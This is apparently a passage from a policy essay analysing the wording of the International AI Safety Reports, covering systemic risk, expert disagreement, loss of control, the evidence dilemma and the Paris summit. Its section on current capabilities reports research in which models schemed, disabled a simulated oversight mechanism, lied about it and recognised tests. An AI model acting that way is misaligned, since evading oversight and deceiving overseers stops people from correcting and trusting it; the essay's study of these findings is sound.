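Bengio was also one of the nine chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the Code's chapter on safety and security. In a statement published with that chapter in July 2025, they wrote that the European Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. Bengio's team finished writing the 2025 Report on 5 December 2024, so for some weeks he worked with both meanings at once.

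Several colleagues also worked on both the report and the Code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Report, and Marietje Schaake, one of its senior advisers, among the nine. It also lists Nitarshan Rajkumar, whose help the report acknowledges, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Rishi Bommasani, from the report's writing group, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, worked on the Code's rules for transparency and copyright.

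These people almost certainly noticed the difference. They could do little to remove it from the Code, which had to follow the Act's definition. Bengio could have renamed the report's category, but the Interim Report had already used the existing name by then.

### Has the double meaning confused anyone?

Scholars have complained that the term is confusing, but mostly about its use within EU law. Hacker and colleagues write that the Act's definition "creates conceptual confusion", chiefly because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP for GPAI models*, warns that the definition's wording could confuse readers about where a risk comes from and how far its effects extend. In March 2024, Truth on the Market's *Systemic Risk and Copyright in the EU AI Act* contrasted the Act's usage with the older one in finance.

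The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter worried about its scope. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the European Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

No official or scholar appears to have reported a case of someone mistaking the report's meaning for the EU's, but the two could be confused. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly article about the Act, uses "systemic risks" for the centralisation of power and disruption of society, which is much closer to the report's meaning than to the Act's.

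The double meaning may have helped the report's reception, though this is an inference. Readers worried about jobs or corporate power would have found those concerns under a serious-sounding term, while readers who knew the term from EU policy might have associated it with pandemics and loss of control. The heading was also easy to accept because it imposed no duties, whereas the same term in the Code affected what companies had to do.

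Bengio's team probably didn't want the ambiguity, since they pointed it out twice. The two camps were arguing over what "systemic risks" should cover while the 2025 Report was being finished, so the term was a strange choice for European readers if the team wanted words that no camp could reject. But the team adopted the heading in May 2024, before that argument began, so the dispute is weak evidence of their reasons for choosing it.

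## How does the report write about experts who disagree?

Paragraph 8 of the rules that the UK government issued in February 2024 requires the writers to "clearly state where expert consensus exists". They must also report "where and why there is disagreement" among experts, and describe it impartially. The rule does not set a test for consensus or a minimum number of experts who must hold a view for it to be included.

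In both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they didn't list the questions. When a sentence begins with "some experts", a reader therefore can't tell whether those experts helped write the report or only wrote papers it draws on.

### The phrases and what they cover

The key findings and executive summary of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describe consensus on three points, none of them about what will happen. The report uses "broad consensus" for two of these, that current general-purpose AI lacks the capabilities to escape human control and that it would help to answer several open questions, including how fast capabilities will advance and how models work internally. The third is a newer "high-level consensus" that people should judge openly released models by marginal risk,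 the standard that Sayash Kapoor's section argues for.

The writers mostly use "some" and "many" for views that fall short of consensus. In the Interim Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, "some experts" worry about biological weapons, while "many economists" expect new jobs to make up for lost ones. "Many" presumably means more than "some", but there is no way to tell how much more.

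The writers occasionally also described how well supported a view was. The Interim Report says that economists consider a dramatic decline in the demand for labour a "relatively fringe" scenario. The 2025 Report says that "some researchers" believe automation could largely eliminate the availability of work, and it calls their claims "controversial". The 2026 Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says only that "other economists argue" that AI could significantly reduce wages and employment if it surpasses people at nearly all tasks. The idea may have gained support among economists over those two years, or the writers may have become more reluctant to rank opinions.

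The report also often describes disagreement as a range between two extremes. Progress in the coming years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid". Some experts think large-scale harms are decades away, and others expect them within a few years. Such sentences represent both extremes fairly, but they don't show where most experts stand, and the two views don't always conflict. According to the Interim Report, some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", while others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely". Someone who puts the chance of a slowdown at 85% and the chance of extremely rapid progress at 5% belongs to both groups.

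The most useful sentences explain why experts disagree, as the rule requires. For example, experts disagree about the pace of progress largely because they disagree about scaling, the practice of training models with ever more computing power and data. Some expect scaling and better versions of existing techniques to fix problems such as unreliability, while others think this will take new research breakthroughs. A policymaker who knows this can watch for evidence that would settle the question, such as whether much larger future models still make the same mistakes.

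The Interim Report also traces disagreement about severe risks to different expectations of "the steps society will take to limit them". Two experts who agree completely about the technology might still disagree about a risk, because one is sure that governments will act to limit it and the other thinks they won't. If a minister heard only the first expert's conclusion that the risk is small, and decided that there was no need to act, the assumption behind that conclusion would be false.

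### Loss of control in three editions

All three editions have a section on loss of control under malfunctions, so readers can compare the wording from one edition to the next.

| | Interim Report, 2024 | 2025 Report | 2026 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI, even when it is clearly causing harm | AI operates outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control" | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible" |
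| Current systems | "Broad agreement" that they pose no significant risk | "Broad consensus" that they lack the capabilities | "Early signs" of relevant capabilities, but not at dangerous levels |
| Expert opinion | Implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration | Implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk that warrants attention | Implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
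| Why experts disagree | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood | The evidence is hard to interpret and extrapolate | Different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment |
| Human extinction | Mentioned only in a quotation from the 2023 statement | An outcome to which "some experts give credence" | An outcome to which "some experts give credence" |

The 2026 section defines loss of control slightly more broadly than the earlier definition did. It would include a runaway system that people could stop only by switching off most of the world's data centres, even though they would have a clear, if ruinous, path to regaining control. The 2026 executive summary keeps the older wording.

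The report changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in its description of expert opinion between May 2024 and January 2025. The writers didn't explain the change. "Modest" sounds slightly higher and vaguer than "low", so it may have suited both people who thought the risk was rising and people who didn't want to commit themselves.

The three positions in the 2025 version mix judgements about probability with judgements about what deserves attention. Experts who find loss of control "implausible" or "likely" are judging its probability, while those who see a modest likelihood that "warrants attention due to its high severity" are also judging whether it deserves attention. Experts who think it likely would presumably agree that it does. Two of the three positions therefore favour taking the risk seriously, and a reader could easily take this for a majority of experts, although the writers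 didn't count how many experts held each position.

The 2026 version merges those two positions. An expert who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 60% could both find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention, so the sentence no longer shows that some people expect the worst. But the 2026 version is better supported. It cites six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they aren't, while the 2025 version cited none for its three positions. It also gives the sceptics' arguments that AI may never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring may catch dangerous behaviour in time.

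The two reports also describe the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement differently. The Interim Report notes that several hundred researchers signed it "though without explicitly referring to loss of control", and adds that scientists' opinions cannot replace research. The 2025 Report says loss of control "was among the concerns" that led people to sign. That is probably true of many of them, but the statement itself doesn't mention loss of control, and Bengio, who also signed, could hardly vouch for everyone else's reasons.

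### Do current systems lack the capabilities?

The 2025 Report states firmly that existing AI systems "are not capable of undermining human control", but it also describes early signs of the relevant skills. An outside organisation tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and found that it had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which means pursuing a goal by evading oversight.

A year later the signs were stronger. Bengio and colleagues described experiments in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising tests, which makes safety test results harder to trust. The writers still concluded that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", but they no longer attributed this to a consensus. They noted that models had shown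 such behaviour only in rudimentary forms and particular laboratory settings, and usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

The evidence in the 2026 Report does not contradict this assurance, but makes it look more temporary than it did a year before. To escape control, AI would probably have to carry out complicated plans on its own over long periods, which Bengio and colleagues thought it could not yet do. But they also reported that the length of time agents could work autonomously had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

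### "Catastrophic" but not "existential"

The three sections on loss of control never use the word "existential", but all use "catastrophic", often to limit the claim. According to the 2025 Report, for example, researchers have described the pathways to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

The writers seem to have avoided the word "existential" in one caption in the 2025 Report. The caption mentions a distinction between sudden "decisive" scenarios and gradual "accumulative" ones. Those terms come from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, but the caption refers only to "scenarios".

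The writers had good reasons to avoid the word, whatever they thought of the two camps. Two roundtables at Bletchley had used it for different dangers, and "catastrophic" was safer because 28 governments had already accepted it in the Declaration. But the writers did not avoid the idea, and their language about it became blunter. In 2024 "extinction" appeared in a quotation, and in 2025 the writers used it themselves to describe what some experts believe.

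### How the IPCC attaches numbers to words

Bengio's team took the IPCC as a model but did not adopt its best-known device for describing uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field, Stocker and colleagues (2010) set it out in a guidance note for the IPCC's authors. When authors can quantify the uncertainty of a finding, they choose from a fixed list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. These are the main ones:

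| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The authors also have a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high and doesn't require probabilities. They place a finding on it by judging whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Confidence is high when there is plenty of good, consistent evidence and low when there are only a few conflicting studies.

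Giving probability terms fixed meanings makes a sentence easier to check and harder to weaken without anyone noticing. Dropping "very" from "very likely", as China and Saudi Arabia proposed in 2007, would have lowered the minimum probability from 90% to 66%. The change from "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" can't be measured this way because neither term has a fixed meaning.

### Does "some experts" hide too much?

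The phrase "some experts" could mean three people or half the field. If a report uses it both for a view that a few people hold on thin evidence and for one that hundreds hold on good evidence, a reader who doesn't know the literature will probably assume that the two views are about equal. The phrase can therefore make a fringe fear look respectable or a well-supported warning look like one opinion among several.

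*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was phrased, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The report's writers could have used such figures to show that concern was widespread but not universal, and that a change of phrasing could move the share by 13 percentage points.

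The main argument against using numbers is that a figure such as "5%" would make a guess look like a measurement, and two of the report's contributors have made it. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters have no sound basis for estimating the probability of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI, and there is no well-tested theory from which to calculate its probability. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can judge rare and unprecedented events.

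This is a strong argument against giving a probability for loss of control, but a much weaker one against using the IPCC's scale of confidence, which exists partly for subjects where probabilities aren't available. The 2025 report could have marked the claim about current systems as having high agreement, and the claim that loss of control is likely within several years as having limited evidence and low agreement. This would have added only a few words and wouldn't have required inventing numbers. The report's paragraphs on gaps in the evidence often give the same information, but readers have to piece it together and can't easily compare one risk with another.

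A scale would have required around a hundred contributors to agree on each rating, in a field where important evidence can appear between the last draft and publication. The writers would also have had to decide whose agreement counted. Asking only people who study loss of control would probably have produced a different answer from asking everyone who works on AI. The writers avoid that decision by saying "some experts", which may be part of the phrase's appeal.

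### Forecasts and scenarios in 2026

In the foreword to the 2026 Report, Bengio said the Report would offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts" to show policymakers the range of possible outcomes. The OECD developed the scenarios, and the forecasts come largely from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from people with good forecasting records.

Some of the forecasts are about inputs, such as the median forecast that 7.4% of American electricity would go to training or running AI by the end of 2030. Others are about performance, such as a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of a set of undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The problems come from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test.

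In a pilot study, researchers asked for the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among "superforecasters", who are skilled at prediction in general. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on projects lasting a month. Unlike the phrase "some experts", these details show who was asked, how far apart the groups are, and which development would raise the superforecasters' estimate.

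The four OECD scenarios all describe the year 2030, and each comes with a historical comparison:

- Progress stalls. AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it remains unreliable and needs a lot of help. The comparison is with the speed of passenger aircraft, which stopped rising around 1960.
- Progress slows. AI is a useful assistant that can work with a computer and remember what matters, but it is poor at learning new skills. The comparison is with the discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s.
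- Progress continues. AI works like an expert collaborator and completes many professional tasks that would take a person a month. The comparison is with Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips.
- Progress accelerates. AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own. The comparison is with DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially for two decades.

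The four scenarios are much more specific than the Interim Report's range of "slow, rapid, or extremely rapid", so a ministry can ask what it would do in each case. But the OECD called all four plausible without giving probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues found little consensus among experts on which was most likely. The scenarios are therefore no more helpful than the earlier range to a reader deciding how much to spend on preparing for the fourth.

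Concrete wording also goes out of date faster, but that is a strength, because a vague sentence can never be proved wrong. The 2026 writers calculated that, if the length of software tasks AI could complete kept doubling every seven months, AI might complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and of several days by 2030. By the end of 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which left little support for the scenario in which progress stalls.

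Under the new method, the report gives numbers for electricity, mathematics and the pace of research, but it gives no probability for loss of control, the most disputed question. That section uses only the terms "implausible" and "sufficiently likely". Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would justify the difference, because forecasters can check a prediction about a mathematics test within a year or two and learn from their mistakes, but they can't build up a record of forecasting human extinction.

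### Ireland's complaint about the tone

Members of the Expert Advisory Panel could record differing views in the Interim Report, and Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member, recorded two. One was that the general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe accepted that the text describes the future as open, but thought the language could suggest that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did. Seoighe thought policymakers might then pay less attention to the report.

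The other was about content. Seoighe wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing risks. Seoighe also called it "a significant omission" that the text didn't discuss human-rights assessments, in which an organisation examines how a system might affect people's rights before building or deploying it.

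Seoighe's dissent does not fully match either camp's position. The complaint about gloom resembles what critics said about the extinction statement, and the request for rights assessments is close to what the present-harm camp demanded. But Seoighe's worry about tone was the practical one that frightening people without offering them a way out tends to make them give up, and someone who feared catastrophe could easily agree.

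The evidence on tone is mixed. The Interim Report says that "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and mentions possible benefits in medicine, education and research. However, it focuses on risk and excludes a full assessment of the benefits and any discussion of policy. A text that describes dangers at length but cannot recommend a response is likely to sound bleak, even if every sentence is fair.

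The 2025 writers gave human choice more prominence. Their last key finding begins, "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future." They added that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism", which is very close to Seoighe's concern, although they didn't mention the dissent. Near the beginning, they also said that AI helps people and organisations most of the time. On the same page, "The stakes are high" appears twice in one paragraph. Seoighe stayed on the panel, and the 2025 Report's contents page lists no appendix of differing views.

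### From the precautionary principle to the "evidence dilemma"

The Interim Report's most openly normative sentence is in its conclusion. The writers expected AI to change people's lives profoundly and thought it might keep advancing quickly, so they concluded that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need" for agreement among experts and for more work on the risks. In its usual form, the principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible damage. The writers used it to ask for little, mainly agreement and money for research, but invoking it was still a bold step in a document that could not make policy recommendations. People who oppose early regulation of AI often reject the principle itself.

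The precautionary principle does not appear in the key findings, executive summary or introduction of the 2025 Report, or in the Interim Report's executive summary. The 2025 Report's introduction leaves policymakers to choose "the appropriate level of prudence and caution", which is hard to reconcile with a principle that largely determines how cautious they should be. In the 2026 Report's section on biological and chemical risks, "precautionary" describes what companies did. OpenAI, for example, added safeguards to a model as a "precautionary approach", without definite evidence that the model was dangerous.

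The 2025 Report emphasizes the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes advances so quickly that policymakers have to decide before there is much evidence. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared or make it too late to reduce the risk at all. The report gives the example of cheating with AI at schools and universities, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI becoming good enough to help.

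The precautionary principle and the dilemma start from the same problem. The dilemma describes both possible mistakes, but only the principle specifies which one to avoid. Describing the mistakes without choosing between them suits a report with no mandate to recommend policies, and it is easier for governments with different attitudes to regulation to accept. By 2026 the dilemma had become central, and Bengio and colleagues described the aim of their work as helping policymakers to navigate it.

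### Is the dilemma even-handed?

One criticism is that the dilemma implicitly favours acting early. In the 2025 wording, acting too soon could produce a useless measure, while waiting could lead to a disaster that nobody can prevent. But early measures can also do harm, for example by protecting large companies from smaller competitors or keeping a useful medical tool off the market. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble earlier technologies. They weren't writing about the report's phrase, but their argument applies to it.

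The 2026 wording partly answers this criticism. It now says that acting too early may lead to "ineffective or even harmful interventions" and that bad measures may become entrenched. The writers also warned policymakers against overreacting to technical advances that might never lead to practical applications. The two sides of the dilemma get more equal weight than they did a year before.

The opposite criticism is that calling a decision a dilemma favours delay, because it suggests that waiting is as defensible as acting, and there is always more evidence to wait for. Stephen Casper, a member of the report's writing group, co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The paper argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, and points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries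 used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It, too, is about a wider habit of argument rather than this particular phrase.

The problem is worse in AI because companies control much of the evidence. The 2025 Report describes an "information gap" between what developers know about their systems and what governments and outside researchers know. If governments wait for proof, a company can delay regulation by publishing less.

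The dilemma also fits some risks much better than others. It fits loss of control well, because waiting for clear evidence might mean waiting too long, but it hardly applies to discrimination, which the 2025 Report lists among the "already well established" harms. A government that has done little about biased hiring tools can't blame a lack of evidence that bias exists, although it may lack evidence about which remedies work.

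The critics on both sides recommend some of the same policies. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements for companies to document their systems and report incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Such rules are worth having even if the worst risks never appear, so a government could adopt them without first deciding which side of the dilemma to fear more.

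## Did either camp reject the wording?

At least one researcher did. On 5 February 2025, a week after the 2025 Report came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objected to several of the report's central terms in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. The claim that nobody could reject the wording is therefore false if taken literally, but Dobbe was nearly alone. The best-known organisations in both camps complained about other things or didn't comment on the report, though those that didn't comment hadn't necessarily accepted the wording.

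### The objection from system safety

Dobbe's argument drew on system safety, a discipline that has studied hazards in software-controlled machinery for decades. Its central claim, which Dobbe took from the engineer Nancy Leveson, is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it and the rules they follow, and not of any single component.

Dobbe's sharpest complaint was about the word "intention". The 2025 Report introduces malfunctions as a source of serious risk when "users have no intention to cause harm", and Dobbe asked whose intentions ought to count. Dobbe argued that a layperson who relies on a faulty chatbot can't be expected to spot the fault. Once the fault is known, though, its developers can foresee the harm, and calling it unintended shifts responsibility from them to the user. Dobbe compared this to a "moral crumple zone", in which a person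 takes the blame for a technological failure they could hardly have prevented. Gebru, Bender and colleagues had made a similar argument about accountability in 2023. Dobbe's complaint also exposes a gap in the three categories, which don't clearly cover harm that a company foresees and accepts.

Dobbe also rejected the glossary's definition of safety as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. In Dobbe's view, that describes reliability, which is neither enough for safety nor always necessary. A face-recognition system can work perfectly and still help someone persecute a minority. A flight can be safe even if the weather model is wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and get fresh measurements on the way. The face-recognition example is the weaker of the two, because the glossary's definition also mentions AI "being used for nefarious purposes" and so allows for the misuse of accurate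 tools.

The glossary's entry for "system" drew a similar objection. It covers models and the software around them but leaves out the user, and Dobbe thought this made it easy to overlook remedies such as training staff or banning a particular use.

Dobbe called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He argued that nobody can state what safety requires without knowing where people will use a system, and that software built for every purpose becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. Hospitals or airlines might do better with simpler tools. This is an objection to the technology, and it depends on "general-purpose AI" being an accurate description of it.

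Dobbe also complained that the writers didn't explain how they had chosen their list of risks or what might be missing from it. But in the same brief, Dobbe called the main conclusions informative, repeated the three headings when summarising them, and welcomed a passage that recommends system safety methods.

The writers evidently didn't regard Dobbe as an enemy. The 2026 Report lists Dobbe as an informal reviewer, and Shalaleh Rismani, one of its core writers, had written with Dobbe about hazard analysis for AI. That edition still uses "Malfunctions" as a heading. Dobbe may well still object to the word, since reviewing a draft doesn't mean accepting its vocabulary.

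### Silence from the present-harm camp

The AI Now Institute had shaped the meaning of "general-purpose AI" in Europe, so its view of the Report's wording would be useful here. Its directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, attended the Paris summit in February 2025, where Bengio's team presented the 2025 Report. In a statement on the summit, they warned that "the false urgency of the global AI arms race" was serving a few companies at the public's expense. They wanted limits on AI's use of energy and other resources, and they wanted workers to have a decisive say in whether employers deploy it. They also objected to the prominence of military AI on the agenda.

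Their complaint is about the industry and the summit itself. They didn't mention the International AI Safety Report, although it has sections on jobs and the environment they could have cited. Perhaps they thought it irrelevant, or hadn't had time to read nearly 300 pages in under two weeks. Neither would mean they accepted its wording. DAIR, the research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, and Data & Society, a research institute in New York, don't appear to have responded publicly to the wording either.

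It is harder to tell whether the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects people and society, rejected the wording. The institute reviewed the Interim Report and both full editions, so it could have objected privately three times, but nobody has published the reviewers' comments. Its name in the acknowledgements shows only that it thought the drafts worth commenting on.

Acceptance is much easier to find among contributors. *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (Okolo, 2024), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes the Interim Report and goes through malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks without questioning any of the labels. Chinasa Okolo had written about the languages and cultures that AI systems represent poorly, and about the divide between rich countries that build AI and poorer ones that don't. Okolo's criticism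 was that governments, researchers and civil-society advocates from the Global South needed a larger part in defining the risks.

Okolo also wrote that the Bletchley summit had commissioned a report on "general-purpose AI", when the commission had said "frontier AI". The Logic, a Canadian business publication, had made the same substitution in May 2024. For these writers, at least, the new term had replaced the old one, and neither mentioned the change.

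Other contributors' praise was more general. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, a repost of the Interim Report's announcement, quotes Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a senior adviser, who called it "timely and authoritative". Marietje Schaake, another adviser, said democratic governance of AI needed independent research, "beyond hype". These endorsements are weak evidence about the wording, because people rarely criticise a document in the press release that launches it, and contributors who share the credit have a reason to praise it.

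The 2025 Report dropped "underrepresentation", Okolo's subject, from the heading on bias, but Okolo stayed in the writing group. Neither Okolo nor Deborah Raji is among the writers of the 2026 Report, which no longer has a section on bias. There is no sign that either left over the wording.

### Approval from the catastrophic-risk camp

Of the outside organisations, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, accepted the wording most clearly. Its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), addressed to President Macron shortly before the Paris summit, repeats the Interim Report's three categories. It lists bias and loss of control side by side under malfunctions without commenting on the pairing.

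The institute had its own priorities, and wanted the summit to build a common understanding of severe global risks, "chiefly loss of control risk". Its one-sentence summary of the 2025 Report mentions jobs, the environment and loss of control, but not bias, privacy or copyright. Because Bengio's team had not ranked the risks, the institute could adopt the categories and add its own ranking. Readers in the present-harm camp could have adopted the same categories with the opposite ranking, but none of the camp's leading organisations seems to have done so.

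Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, used the 2025 Report to criticize the Paris summit. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought the summit's tone was out of touch with the speed of progress. He pointed out that the experts had to record important advances made between finishing the text in December 2024 and publishing it in January.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who believes advanced AI could kill everyone, came closer to rejecting part of the vocabulary. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz complained that the governments' draft statement dealt with market concentration and the job market but not with "any actual risks from AI". The 2025 Report lists both subjects under systemic risks, so that standard would exclude at least two of its 13 risks. But the complaint was about the priorities of a statement that left out catastrophe altogether. It doesn't show that Mowshowitz would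 have objected to including jobs in a document that also had ten pages on loss of control.

Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, appears to have objected to the terms. Their silence, like that of DAIR and Data & Society, proves little. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed with Dobbe among the informal reviewers of the 2026 Report.

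Neither camp campaigned against the words. Outside the circle of contributors and reviewers, some of the catastrophic-risk camp's organisations cited the report to support their arguments, while those of the present-harm camp mostly ignored it. The title may have contributed to this, since "AI safety" was by then associated with the catastrophic-risk camp, and so may Bengio's signature on the extinction statement. Bengio was himself concerned about corporate power, so indifference to it can't have been the reason. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, published the day the 2026 Report came out, he made a complaint that Kak and Myers West could have agreed with much of, that people pay too little attention to the risk that companies will use AI to build monopolies and politicians will use it to entrench themselves.

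### Paris and the objection to "safety"

The strongest opposition in 2025 came from people who disliked any talk of AI risk. They said little about the term "general-purpose AI" or the three risk categories.

France's minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, co-signed a foreword to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that included the words "safety brings trust!" But less than two weeks later, at the summit France hosted in Paris, the report was discussed in a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes a side event, with company executives on the main stage. Banners in the hall read "Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, and the summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, used the phrase "science fiction"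 to dismiss existential risks.

Fifty-eight countries signed the Paris summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Knott noted in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the signatories didn't mention the International AI Safety Report. RUSI found that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" too, so this was hardly a victory for the present-harm camp.

US Vice President JD Vance went further than the hosts. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, before turning to AI opportunity. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Vance promised to avoid an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and suggested that large companies ask for safety rules to hold back smaller rivals.

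Vance objected to organising AI policy around the dangers of AI, so different headings would presumably not have changed his view. Bengio's team had not recommended any regulation, but regulators can draw on a long list of dangers, and Vance thought there was already too much regulation.

Although Sayash Kapoor had helped write the 2025 Report, he had some sympathy with Vance's complaint. He told Ali that Vance was partly reacting to the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. But he also warned that companies will take bigger risks with their products if a government openly disavows safety. A contributor could thus defend the Report's evidence and still object to how other people used the word "safety".

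Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, criticized the term "AI safety" itself. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), he argues that policymakers in 2023 were embarrassed to endorse fears of extinction but afraid to dismiss them. He says they therefore embraced "AI safety" as a "malleable term" that let them "mollify the AI doomers" while working on national security, hacking and disinformation.

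This is nearly the same as the hypothesis about Bengio's wording, but it concerns politicians and a different phrase. MacCarthy offered it as an interpretation and didn't cite anyone who admitted to such a motive. MacCarthy also thought the tactic had failed, because people had always taken "AI safety" to mean stopping AI from escaping human control. If that's right, a vague term can satisfy two camps and still annoy a third group that understands it in only one sense.

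MacCarthy didn't discuss the International AI Safety Report and would probably have accepted most of its contents. The article counts disinformation, cyberattacks, algorithmic bias and novices making biological weapons as real risks, all of which were in the 2025 Report. MacCarthy rejected the idea of losing control of AI, so the complaint is partly about evidence. A year later, Bengio told Transformer that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that frontier models were now showing early signs of deception and cheating.

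Britain renamed its testing body soon after the summit, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute still housed the secretariat that supports Bengio's team, and the 2026 edition of the report kept "safety" in its title.

### Which governments adopted the terms?

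Few official texts show clear signs of taking their vocabulary from the report. Most of the report's terms predate it, so a government may have taken "general-purpose AI" from European law or "loss of control" from the British discussion paper of 2023.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference in Singapore, is the best example of direct borrowing. It defines its subject by "following the International AI Safety Report". It uses "AI systems" to mean general-purpose ones and, like Bengio's team, includes systems that need adapting before they can handle many kinds of task. But the researchers who wrote it included Bengio, Stuart Russell and Stephen Casper, so some of them had helped to write the definition they adopted.

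The next edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared on a government body's website in July 2026. Its chapter on assessing risk has a separate section on loss of control. Bengio's team had put that risk under malfunctions, next to bias, but the editors in Singapore evidently saw no need to follow that arrangement.

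The UK government still uses the older term when it describes the 2025 Report's mandate as understanding "frontier AI risks". In the forewords to the 2026 Report, the British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about "AI", while India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote about "general-purpose AI systems". Vaishnaw added that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion. This idea of safety is broader than the 2025 glossary's and resembles Okolo's request for wider participation.

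Bengio also kept using "frontier". In the press release for the 2026 Report, the Chair's office quotes him on "the rapid evolution of frontier AI". If his team avoided the word in 2024 because it gave offence, he had stopped worrying about that by 2026. But offence may never have been a worry, in which case the practical reasons better explain the change.

A government can accept a report's terms without repeating them. Ministers from two governments signed forewords in both full editions, and none objected to the vocabulary. The only differing views in the Interim Report are from Ireland's panel member, and they concern the report's tone and what it left out.

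### Why is the United States missing from the 2026 list?

The 2025 Report lists Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce as the American member of the Expert Advisory Panel. The 2026 Report lists the same nominating countries except the United States, which leaves 29. Bengio and colleagues could still refer to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations" because the EU, the OECD and the UN bring the total to 32.

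The change seems to have come late. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) still described a panel from 30 countries that November. If the thirtieth was the United States, it dropped out in about the last two months before the 2026 Report was published. Bengio's account fits this timing. Asked about the absence when the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier versions but had declined to sign the final one. Panel members advise on the text but don't approve it, so by "sign" Bengio presumably meant that the government didn't want its name on it.

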